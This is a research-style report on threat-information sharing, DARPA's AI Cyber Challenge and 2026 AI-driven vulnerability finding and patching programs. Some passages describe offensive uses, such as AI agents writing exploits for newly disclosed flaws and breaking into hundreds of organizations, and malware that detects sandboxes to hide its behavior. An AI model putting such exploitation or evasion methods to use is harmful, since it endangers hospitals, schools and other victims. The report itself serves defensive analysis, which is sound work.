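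The overlap between the two vendors' feeds gives a rough estimate of how much both missed. Over several months in 2018, 13 percent of the first vendor's indicators also appeared in the second's feed, and 1.3 percent of the second's appeared in the first's. If the two searched independently, the second vendor had found about 13 percent of all the indicators there were to find, and the first about 1.3 percent. Together they would have found about 14 percent (1 − 0.87 × 0.987) and missed the other 86 percent. The true share found would be higher if the vendors watched different parts of the internet, and lower if both tended to notice the same careless attackers.

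When an indicator appeared in both feeds, the second vendor listed it more than a month after the first, on average. This estimate is based on only 44 indicators, so the exact delay is uncertain. It also excludes every indicator that only one vendor found.

Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid services. Most cared less about how many attacks a feed missed than about how much of their analysts' time it wasted. A customer of one of the two vendors might receive about 2,500 indicators a month, while one free feed in the study by Li and colleagues added almost that many new addresses every day. For a hospital with one technician, a short list that misses most attacks may be more useful than a long one that the technician has no time to read.

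One interviewee, who led a threat team at an oil and gas company, often got information earlier from other companies in the sector than from paid vendors. ISACs provide this kind of exchange. But this evidence comes from only one person, and ISACs rarely let outsiders measure what their members send one another.

### Four thousand volunteers

The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition was a threat-information sharing group with no entry requirements. Joshua Saxe of the security company Sophos founded it on 19 March 2020 to collect information about criminals who were exploiting the pandemic. Its blocklist, a list of domain names to avoid, was a public good that anyone could use. The coalition had 1,500 members after a week and more than 4,000 after three months.

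Bouwman and colleagues joined the coalition openly and tracked its output. Of the 738 members who signed up to the main platform for submitting indicators, 47 submitted any, and ten of those made 90 percent of the submissions. This resembles open-source software, where a few people write most of the code, and Varian's result that the most motivated member does the work. But some of the other coalition members contributed by checking submissions, writing advisories or passing on warnings to their employers.

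Most of the final list came from security companies, and the volunteers' submissions contributed little. To keep out mistakes, the organizers checked each domain with VirusTotal, which combines the results of many security scanners. A domain went directly onto the list only if at least ten scanners had already flagged it as malicious. Only 5 percent of the domains that members had submitted through the platform passed this check.

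This rule worked against the coalition's purpose. It had set out to find threats that existing defenses missed, but a domain that ten scanners recognize is one that existing defenses have already found. Bouwman and colleagues compared the date on which each domain joined the list with the date on which domain registries, web browsers or others first acted against it:

| | All listed domains | Domains with pandemic-related names |
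|---|---|---|
| Number on the list | 46,832 | 1,229 |
| Existing defenses acted first | 58.4% | 25.1% |
| The list was first, or nobody else acted | 41.6% (about 19,500) | 74.9% (about 920) |

The coalition therefore added most where the threat was new, but new threats made up less than 3 percent of its list. A looser rule would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. The researchers visited 250 domains from the coalition's list and 250 from a list by the company DomainTools that targeted only pandemic-related domains. Pandemic scams made up 6 percent of the DomainTools sample and 2 percent of the coalition's. But legitimate sites, such as that of a welding equipment supplier in Wuhan, made up 13 percent of the DomainTools sample, compared with 1 percent of the coalition's.

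A group could reduce this conflict by publishing two lists, one safe enough to block automatically and one for analysts to investigate. The coalition had a list for analysts at first but later dropped it to avoid errors. In June it introduced a tool that let all members help check domains, but most of them had already stopped taking part. Activity had peaked a week and a half after the coalition's founding, and by July the public channels had fewer than ten posts a day.

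*Lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (Sophos, 2020) explains that the organizers chose tasks such as publishing a blocklist because they expected members with jobs and families to have limited time, and that they would have achieved less if they had tried to help police shut down criminal operations. A coalition against a capability leader would need some of those harder tasks done for years, which probably requires paid staff.

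### What owners do when someone warns them

None of these studies can show whether shared information prevents break-ins, and Jin and colleagues note that there is little research on how well sharing prevents them. The closest evidence comes from trials in which researchers warned some owners of vulnerable machines and compared them with owners they had not warned.

The best-known trial concerned Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. After the flaw became public on 7 April 2014, Zakir Durumeric and his colleagues looked for servers that were still vulnerable and randomly divided their operators into two groups. They emailed warnings to the first group on 28 April and to the second about a week later. Before the second group received its warning, 39.5 percent of the first group had patched, compared with 26.8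 percent of the second.

Because recipients were chosen at random, the email probably caused the difference. It raised the patching rate by nearly half, and about one in eight recipients patched because of it. That is a good result for a single message, since these operators had left their systems unpatched through three weeks of worldwide news coverage. But 60 percent of recipients still hadn't patched, which would leave a group of linked networks open to attack.

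*You've Got Vulnerability* (Frank Li, Durumeric and others, 2016) tested different kinds of warnings about exposed industrial control systems, gaps in firewalls and machines that attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic. Some warnings went directly to a network's listed technical contacts, and others went through national CERTs or US-CERT. Direct messages that explained the problem in full worked best, and significantly better than no message. Even so, most recipients did nothing, those who acted often fixed only some of their machines, and reminders did not help.

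This is awkward for pools that send everything through a central body. A CERT knows the organizations in its country and may have more authority than an unknown researcher, but a warning can stall at each additional step. A pact could call for every member to name someone who can receive warnings at any hour and has permission to act on them. It could also allow members to warn one another directly while informing the CERT.

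The trials measured whether owners fixed known flaws, not whether they blocked an address or found an intruder. Fixing a flaw usually takes more work than importing a blocklist, so people may act on indicators more readily. Both trials also predate AI that could help owners install fixes or help attackers find unpatched machines.

### Who organizes sharing and who pays

Sharing has worked well when a group had one opponent and a specific task. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Each infected computer checked for instructions at domain names that the worm generated from the date, so anyone who worked out the formula could predict the names. Microsoft, security researchers and the organizations that run internet domains formed the Conficker Working Group and registered or blocked the names before the worm's authors could use them.

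The worm's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 national and other top-level domains. Each infected computer tried 500 of them. Blocking the names became a weakest-link task, because if a single registry overlooked one name, the creators could reach about 1 percent of the infected computers that day. The group persuaded registries around the world to cooperate and largely kept the creators from controlling the worm this way, but they could also pass updates from one infected computer to another. In its own review, the group counted its failure to clean up infected machines, which depended on millions of owners, as its main shortcoming.

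Automated exchange on a national scale has done worse. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs a free program called Automated Indicator Sharing, which sends indicators directly between the government's computers and those of participants. Its inspector general said in several audits that the indicators often lacked the context needed to act on them. A 2024 audit found that the number of indicators fell by 93 percent from 2020 to 2022 and that participation also declined. Much of the drop came after one federal agency stopped contributing. Like the volunteer coalition, the program looked broad but depended on very few contributors.

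The European Union relies more on legal requirements. Its CSIRTs network, created under a 2016 directive, connects member states' national incident teams. A newer directive, NIS2, requires important organizations to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. This overcomes some of the reluctance to report, but the reports go to a national authority, and other hospitals benefit only if it turns those reports into warnings and sends them out in time.

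In the United States, companies share threat information voluntarily, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share indicators according to its rules. The law lapsed on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown. Congress revived it in November, but only until the end of January 2026, and later extended it to the end of September 2026. No one has measured how much sharing the first lapse prevented. Extensions of a few months make it hard for companies to build sharing programs that rely on the law, because their lawyers can't be sure its protection will last.

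Federal money for the Multi-State ISAC, which serves American state and local governments, ended on the same day the law first lapsed. The Center for Internet Security, which runs the ISAC, began charging for membership, which turned the ISAC from something close to a public good for local governments into a club good. A small town with one technician has the most to gain from other people's warnings but is also likely to find the fee hardest to justify. If it drops out, the remaining members no longer hear about attacks that may start there because its defenses are weak.

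The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an additional center, an AI-ISAC, under the Department of Homeland Security. It would share information about threats to and from AI systems with operators of critical infrastructure. It could be valuable because AI developers see attempts at misuse that hospitals cannot. Its usefulness to middle powers would depend on whether foreign members could join, and it would offer them little protection if the state running it were the capability leader they feared.

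### When AI varies every attack

An indicator helps the next victim only if the attacker uses the same address or file again. Attackers often changed both even before they had capable AI. Li and colleagues found that most addresses entered a feed only once. Facebook's exchange contributed 944,257 file fingerprints, and more than 99.99 percent of those the researchers could compare appeared in no other feed. Changing a single character in a program gives it a new fingerprint, and AI can rewrite the entire program for each victim. If an attacker does this to 30 hospitals, the fingerprint from the first is useless to the other 29, however quickly they receive it.

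Addresses and domains should stay useful for longer, because AI can write new code but someone still has to rent or hijack each server. However, an attacker who strikes all thirty hospitals within an hour can use a single address for all of them, since even the fastest vendors that Galloway and colleagues observed would probably not have warned many hospitals in time.

Attackers also adapt to malware analysis. Vendors run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated computer where malware can do no harm. Galloway and colleagues found more than 800 files, uploaded to VirusTotal within 90 days in early 2025, that contained the addresses of particular sandboxes. Malware that detects a sandbox can hide its harmful behavior there. When the researchers imitated this tactic, the number of vendors that received the extracted indicators fell by 25 percent. Many sandboxes are easy to recognize because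 they look alike, so AI that tailors each program to its surroundings could increase this loss. Vendors could make their sandboxes harder to recognize by varying how they look.

The security analyst David Bianco described the general problem in 2013 as a "pyramid of pain". File fingerprints are at the bottom, because attackers can change them with almost no effort. Addresses and domains come next, followed by the traces an attacker's tools leave and then the tools themselves. The attacker's methods are at the top. For example, someone who wants to hold a hospital to ransom has to find its backups and delete or encrypt them, whichever program they use. Members could therefore share a rule that raises an alarm when an account that normally reads patient records starts deleting backups.

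Rules about behavior are harder to share than addresses. Administrators sometimes have good reasons to delete backups, so each hospital has to adjust the rule to its own routines, and a hospital with a single technician may not manage this. An ISAC or a vendor could run the rules for its members, as Microsoft did for many organizations in Ukraine, but the members would then depend on it. Descriptions of attackers' methods are also scattered through written reports. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori et al., 2026) says that knowledge of which groups attack whom over the long term remains fragmented because few structured datasets exist. AI may help by turning reports into rules that software can use, although someone would have to check the results.

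Members can also share whole malicious programs, not just the addresses found in them, so that several teams can look for features that stay the same when AI rewrites the rest. Galloway and colleagues found that vendors shared domains much more often than programs, so recipients mostly received the part that attackers can most easily replace.

Warnings about a member's own weaknesses don't depend on recognizing the attacker. If a hospital has left a remote-access system open to the internet, closing it stops every variant of an attack that would have come through it. A pool could continuously scan its members' networks and send each member a list of its problems, using the detailed, direct messages that worked best in the 2016 trial. These lists would be useful to an attacker, so the scanning body would have to guard them closely and send each member only its own results.

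AI developers may be able to contribute the most unusual information. In the 2025 espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent, the company could connect attacks that most of the victims would have thought were unrelated. It could also close the attackers' accounts, which the victims could not have done by exchanging addresses. A developer can do this only if the attackers use its service. A capability leader that runs its own model, or a criminal group that runs an open-weight one, leaves no such record with an outside company, so the members would have to detect the attack from activity on their own networks.

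## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge as a test of shared repair tools

A patch, unlike a file fingerprint, stays useful even if AI rewrites the attacker's program for each victim. From 2023 to 2025, the US defense research agency DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition to build cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair software vulnerabilities without human help. All seven finalists then released their systems as open-source software. The competition therefore tested whether a government can buy a repair tool that any hospital, company or small state can use.

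The test was controlled in that the finalists faced the same tasks with the same budgets, and the organizers knew which flaws they had planted. But no human programmers attempted the tasks for comparison, and each system had only one scored run.

### The final

The challenge began with 42 teams, and a semifinal in August 2024 cut them to seven. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seven systems then worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source programs, such as the network analyzer Wireshark. The 48 scored tasks contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java programs. The systems had to search a whole program in 16 tasks and examine a recent change to a program in the other 32.

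Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on commercial language models. The teams' systems had no internet access except to approved models and the resources needed to build the systems, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper.

Scores reflected how much work a submission would save a maintainer. A proof of a flaw, meaning an input that makes the program crash or misbehave, earned up to 2 points, and a valid patch up to 6. Systems earned up to 1 point for judging whether an outside report described a real flaw. They could also gain or lose up to 7 points by grouping submissions they believed concerned the same flaw. Early proofs and patches earned twice as much as last-minute ones.

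The penalty for inaccuracy was mild. A system lost 6 percent of its points on a task if 50 percent of its submissions were correct, and 13 percent if 40 percent were correct. These figures fit a penalty of (1 − a)^4, where a is the share of correct submissions. A volunteer who had to read one false report for every true one would probably want a harsher rule.

### One flaw, from crash to repair

One of the planted flaws was in systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux computers. A cyber reasoning system looked for it by first compiling systemd with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. It then ran a fuzzer, which tries huge numbers of varied inputs until one triggers a failure. Small programs called harnesses each passed these inputs to one part of systemd.

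The flaw left a dangling pointer, a reference to memory that the program had already released. The same input had to run twice before systemd crashed. The organizers ran each proof 100 times by default, but some systems tried each proof only once and threw away valid ones.

A system that kept its proof gave the crash report and the surrounding code to a language model, which looked for the cause and wrote a patch. The system then rebuilt systemd, checked that the proof no longer crashed it, and usually ran the project's own tests. The organizers tested patches against all seven teams' proofs. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes part of the winner's repair system, says they also checked patches by hand after the round.

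The manual check was necessary because a wrong patch can pass every automated one. When Zhang and colleagues later gave the systemd flaw to ordinary coding agents, some patches changed only the code that called a faulty memory function and left the function itself broken. Another patch stopped the crash but created a memory leak, meaning the program no longer released memory it had finished using. At least one finalist had repaired the flaw correctly.

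### The winner's ensemble and the cheaper designs

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the challenge with Atlantis. The system combined several independent methods of finding flaws with eight patching agents, so that one could succeed where another failed. Trail of Bits, a small New York company, designed its system, Buttercup, to split the work into simple steps that mid-priced models could handle. Theori let language models direct most of the work in its system, RoboDuck. FuzzingBrain's team used AI to write over 90 percent of the system's code and had it try 23 simple strategies.

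The results below come from Zhang and colleagues. The numbers of valid submissions follow from their accuracy rates:

| Team and system | Score | Spending | Valid proofs | Valid patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, Atlantis | 392.8 | $103,300 | 43 | 31 of 37 |
| Trail of Bits, Buttercup | 219.4 | $39,600 | 28 | 19 of 24 |
| Theori, RoboDuck | 210.7 | $31,800 | 34 | 20 of 63 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | $75,400 | 28 | 14 of 60 |
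| Shellphish, Artiphishell | 135.9 | $57,800 | 28 | 11 of 11 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug, BugBuster | 105.0 | $39,800 | 41 | 3 of 4 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | 1 | 1 of 3 |

RoboDuck earned 6.6 points per $1,000 and Atlantis 3.8. This comparison exaggerates how wasteful Atlantis's ensemble was, because RoboDuck, like Buttercup, largely stopped scoring partway through the final and so had less opportunity to spend. BugBuster is better evidence that a cheap search can work. It relied mainly on traditional fuzzing and produced almost as many valid proofs as Atlantis, but spent $1,100 on language models compared with Atlantis's $29,400.

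### Results, denominators and costs

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43, which is 68 percent of those planted and 80 percent of those found. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) wrongly describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws found. CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* gives 77 percent found and 61 percent patched, because it uses the organizers' original count of 70 planted flaws, which they later corrected to 63.

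In the semifinal, the systems found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. Some of the later improvement may come from a rule change. At that stage, a system got credit for a patch only if it had itself proved the flaw, and the organizers dropped this requirement for the final.

Pooling the seven systems' results helped, but less than it would have if they had searched independently. At the rates in the table, seven independent searches would have missed at most about two planted flaws, even if six of each leading system's proofs concerned real flaws rather than planted ones, as FuzzingBrain reports for its own. The seven systems together missed nine. Some flaws were hard for every system, and outages may have overlapped. The systems also had a lot in common, since all used fuzzers and about 94 percent of their spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Members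 who pool such tools can therefore expect them to miss some of the same flaws.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of them, six in C and 12 in Java. It also counted 11 patches, all for Java according to CyberScoop. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27 issues, not all of which mattered for security. For example, the Apache POI project tells users to expect errors when it processes documents, so it doesn't treat such errors as vulnerabilities. Maintainers had already fixed some of the other issues.

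Costs are harder to interpret. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives an average of about $152 per successful task, which could be a proof of a flaw, a patch, a judgment on a report or a correct grouping. At that average, the $359,000 it gives for total spending would imply about 2,360 successes. But the figures in Zhang and colleagues' paper, which exclude duplicates, imply only about 430 correct submissions, or more than $800 each. The organizers may have counted duplicates, since Lacrosse alone submitted over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

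Dividing all the spending by the 99 valid patches gives a cost of about $3,600 per patch. That is much more than $152, though it could still be a good price for a patch that protects thousands of organizations. These figures exclude the cost of developing the systems. Prizes for the whole challenge totaled $30.5 million, according to Woeste.

### Why reliability mattered more than new techniques

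Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to stability. One Wireshark task required about a terabyte of disk space and probably contributed to the failures of Buttercup and RoboDuck. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory and never recovered. BugBuster lost most of its patch points because of a fault in its submission software. Even Atlantis failed on every Apache POI task while still signaling that it was running.

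The paper's lead authors belong to the winning team and might be inclined to praise an ensemble that kept working. But the organizers and members of two other teams are also authors, and the paper openly describes Atlantis's failures.

Zhang and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same 63 flaws to find out how hard the tasks were. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of them. A minimal patching agent correctly repaired 31, and Anthropic's Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, repaired 33. The language models for the two patching tests cost about $340 in total. The researchers conclude that a system that applied these methods reliably would have ranked in the top three. This comparison slightly favors the simple methods, because the tests supplied the fuzzer with the harnesses that led to a flaw and the agents with working proofs, neither of which a hospital would have.

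For a coalition, this suggests paying engineers to keep a simple system running before paying researchers to invent a better one.

Working faster can also make patches less accurate. Only 32 percent of RoboDuck's patches and 23 percent of FuzzingBrain's were valid, mainly because each system submitted bursts of bad patches on a few tasks. RoboDuck outscored Buttercup before the accuracy penalty but fell behind after it was applied. Volunteer maintainers would have had to spend time reading and rejecting the bad patches.

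### After the release

More than half a year after the final, the seven released systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams", according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They depended on a cloud environment that the organizers had shut down, and Atlantis required more than 20 virtual machines. Some teams had added versions or instructions for a single machine, but nobody could easily combine one team's fuzzer with another's patching agent.

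The prizes had therefore paid for the invention of a public good but not for its upkeep, which is still exposed to free riding.

OSS-CRS is an attempt to solve this problem with a common platform on which different systems can run and exchange results. Its creators, most of them from the university behind Atlantis, moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding components to it. Moving each component took between one and just over four person-days. They then searched eight open-source programs on one machine with 32 processor cores, spending at most $50 on language models per search. They found ten new flaws, three of them severe. If each program required one search, the models cost at most $40 per flaw. By the time they published their results, maintainers had fixed three of the ten flaws and confirmed one more.

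OSS-CRS joined the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). OpenSSF now has a special interest group for cyber reasoning systems, hosts FuzzingBrain, and offers people to check reports and patches before they reach maintainers. In August 2026, Chin and colleagues still described most of the released systems as largely unusable by outsiders.

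The teams themselves have kept finding flaws. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software. By March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw.

By February, FuzzingBrain had reported 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 of the flaws and fixed 36. Its total later reached 103 reports in 56 projects, with 70 reports confirmed. These are the team's own figures, but many of the reports have public entries that outsiders can check. Trail of Bits counts 2,036 potential bugs reported through a broader AI program that covers 70 codebases, and projects have accepted fixes for 466 of those bugs. It is unclear how much of this work used Buttercup.

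Accepted fixes are good evidence that the technology works on real software, but weaker evidence of routine use, because the specialists who built the systems also ran them. By comparison, more than 1,000 projects can already use Google's OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Nobody appears to have published a count of maintainers who run a complete cyber reasoning system on every new release.

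Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower still. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Others did not understand how the system would work in their environment, thought their own staff were sufficient, or could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success working with the US health department on a project that finds and fixes flaws in medical devices. If suppliers run such a tool, hospitals that would never run it themselves can benefit.

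### Cost and dependence compared with frontier models

The finalists describe their systems as a cheaper alternative to the frontier models of 2026. A Trail of Bits director told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching with Claude without realizing it and find little of value. The OSS-CRS experiment, which had a $50 limit, shows that useful searches can cost much less. But nobody has compared the released systems with the newest models on the same programs and budget. Theori also has a financial interest in the claim, because it sells a product based on its system.

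Ordinary coding agents have also improved quickly. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports February 2026 tests of ten combinations of agents and models on the 63 planted flaws. The best correctly patched about 45, compared with 33 for Claude Code with a 2025 model. All seven finalists together patched 43, but they had to find the flaws first, whereas the agents were given a crashing input and a crash report.

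Better models did not remove the need for human review, because 20 to 40 percent of the patches that passed every automated check were still wrong, depending on the combination. Choosing the best of three agents' patches usually helped, so some of the benefit of Atlantis's ensemble is now available without its complexity.

The finalists' tools run on commercial models, so the choice between open tools and frontier models is also less clear than the finalists suggest. A middle power can download Atlantis, but it would need replacement models if the United States cut off access to the commercial ones, as it did with Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026. OSS-CRS can send requests to models on a user's own computers, but how well the systems would perform with open-weight models is largely unknown. Only one finalist used a customized open model in the final, and only for part of its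 patching work.

### Whether attackers gain as much

Attackers can download these systems too, and they need only the part that finds flaws, because they don't have to write a correct patch or persuade a maintainer to accept it. A former US homeland security official warned in Cybersecurity Dive that such tools could help attackers, but did not point to a case. No public report seems to link an attack to one of the seven systems, but this proves little because attackers seldom reveal how they found a flaw. Moving a component to a new platform took days, and a competent criminal group could spare that time more easily than a hospital with one technician.

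Defenders can benefit more if they search first. Suppose maintainers use a system that finds 60 percent of a program's flaws, and they patch those flaws before release. If an attacker then runs the same system and its results are independent of the first search, it will find 60 percent of the remaining 40 percent, or 24 percent of the original flaws. If the system always misses the same flaws, the attacker will find none. Shared blind spots therefore make a group's search less complete, but they also prevent attackers who use the same tool from finding the flaws the group missed.

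Open tools can remove the advantage of attackers who depend on the same tools, but they only reduce the advantage of a capability leader with a better system. If that system independently finds 90 percent of flaws, it will still find 36 percent of the original flaws after repairs with the open tools.

Software that is already in use is more exposed, because the attacker can start searching on the same day as the maintainers. The finalists' systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. But Jim O'Neill, then deputy US health secretary, said at the final that patching a flaw in health care can take an average of 491 days, CyberScoop reported. At that rate, even a tool that found flaws and wrote patches almost instantly would leave hospitals exposed for more than a year.

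### Planted flaws and ready-made harnesses

Planted flaws may have been easier to find than real ones. The changes that contained them were small, at 163 to 1,407 lines, and a few of the flaws were artificial backdoors marked with the word "flag". But planting flaws made it less likely that the answers were in the language models' training data, and it let the organizers count what the systems missed. The systems have since found real flaws, which shows that they work outside the competition, but nobody knows how many others they missed in the same programs.

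The harnesses were a bigger help. The organizers did not score five additional tasks that lacked them. OSS-CRS also works only on programs that have at least one harness and are packaged for OSS-Fuzz, which excludes much of the software that hospitals and utilities depend on.

FuzzingBrain has since reduced this obstacle for open-source code. A faulty harness can cause false alarms or hide real flaws, so its team checked 586 existing harnesses and proposed 53 repairs. The team then generated 472 new harnesses for 58 code libraries connected with Google's Chromium browser project and reported 30 vulnerabilities. Its checks also identified 52 crashes that it decided not to report.

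Medical devices are harder because their makers seldom publish the source code. Trail of Bits had to build a new system to examine their machine code. To protect its hospitals, a coalition would need either the makers' source code or separate tools for machine code, and the 2025 final tested neither.

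## Shared vulnerability finding and patching in 2026

While DARPA's finalists were looking for users, the companies with the most capable AI began searching widely used software for flaws themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, soon had their own programs. The models found many flaws, but people have repaired them much more slowly, especially in software that depends on volunteers.

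### What a patch tells attackers

A patch is a public good once a maintainer has written it, but it protects only the users who install it. Publishing it also shows attackers where the flaw was. For example, if a patch adds one line that rejects file names longer than 255 characters, anyone who compares the old code with the new can guess that a longer name breaks the old version and try it on users who haven't updated. Turning such a hint into an exploit, or working attack, used to take skill and time. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built exploits for recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows within hours, at about $2,000 each, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*.

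Attackers have used cheaper models to exploit newly disclosed flaws. On 31 August, one person used a few hundred AI agents, running on an open-weight model, to attack a print-management server that schools and offices use. Two flaws in the server had been public for four days. The agents wrote exploits and broke into the first victim in under four hours, then into 11 organizations in 26 seconds the next morning. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools (Ezra and Zhang, 2026, *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*).

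Average times from disclosure to exploit are less certain than times for single cases. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) gives a widely quoted estimate of under 20 hours, but also points to a critic who doubts the estimate's relevance. Industry reports cited in The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* put the average at under seven days in 2025, down from 63 in 2018. The median time organizations took to finish patching recently rose from 32 to 43 days. A typical organization may therefore stay exposed for about five weeks after an exploit exists.

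Most flaws are never exploited, however. Google's threat analysts saw attacks on only 0.23 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). But they counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The number of exploited zero-days rose from about 8 a month to 11, which implies that the number of flaws exploited after disclosure rose from fewer than 3 a month to between 6 and 7. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited vulnerabilities wasn't rising from year to year. The two companies keep separate lists and cover different months, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

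Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready has also become harder. In October, attackers began trying to exploit two leaked flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites, either four days or 12 hours before the fix came out (accounts differ). *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an undisclosed flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about".

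### From candidates to patches

Anthropic (2026) maintains a dashboard with a running count of the vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software. The November figures below come from that dashboard, and most of the May figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
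| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed, mostly by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, which had gone to 680 projects. The largest loss came much earlier in the process, with about 28,400 candidates neither reviewed nor sent to a maintainer. Reviewers had judged 6,009 flaws valid, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 of these to maintainers after review. That left a gap of 4,147, up from 1,259 in May. The gap includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers would decline to fix, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others.

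The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched roughly three flaws a day throughout. Anthropic's count of patches rose from 97 in May to 421 when Garrity examined it in September and 629 in November. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even with no new reports.

The 12 percent figure is a little unfair to the maintainers, because many of the reports were only weeks old. By September, Anthropic's public ledger listed about 2,300 flaws as reported. Even if all 629 patches were for those older flaws, maintainers had fixed only 27 percent of them.

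Anthropic counts its own results, and several of its figures have limitations. The 3,225 reports that skipped outside review may include false alarms. Of the reviewed findings, 94 percent proved valid, but this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. Reviewers also started with the findings that looked most serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its totals in November, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings.

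The ledger contains a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. This makes it hard to rewrite a finding, but the fingerprint can't show whether the flaw mattered or whether anyone fixed it.

Garrity found only 217 fixed flaws in the ledger in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That would be 4 percent of the reported flaws instead of 12 percent. The ledger and the dashboard show almost the same number of flaws reported by Anthropic (5,083 and 5,087), so the dispute is about how many have patches. Anthropic didn't respond to the magazine before publication.

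Severity ratings are another weak point. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the model rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Garrity also found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Each of these late reports wasted a little effort, and the earlier patches suggest that others can find what Anthropic's models find.

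### Companies and volunteers

Companies that fix their own code have done much better than open-source projects. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Business customers used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. The comparison with the open-source rate of three a day is rough, because nobody has compared the difficulty of the two sets of flaws. But Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a company can assign its own staff to the work, whereas an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer.

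There are few such volunteers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research finding that in 94 percent of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 percent of the year's new code. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

curl, a data transfer tool with an estimated thirty billion installations, is an example of how the problem has changed. At the start of the year, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained about worthless AI-written reports. The project closed its bug bounty, which had paid people for reporting flaws through the platform HackerOne, but later returned to the platform because reports were easier to manage there, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. Stenberg writes that worthless reports have almost disappeared since the spring, and that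 curl now has the harder problem of handling a large number of good ones.

In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends AI-written reports to maintainers who ask for them, without human review. Testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version and judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were valid but duplicates, and one was wrong, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026).

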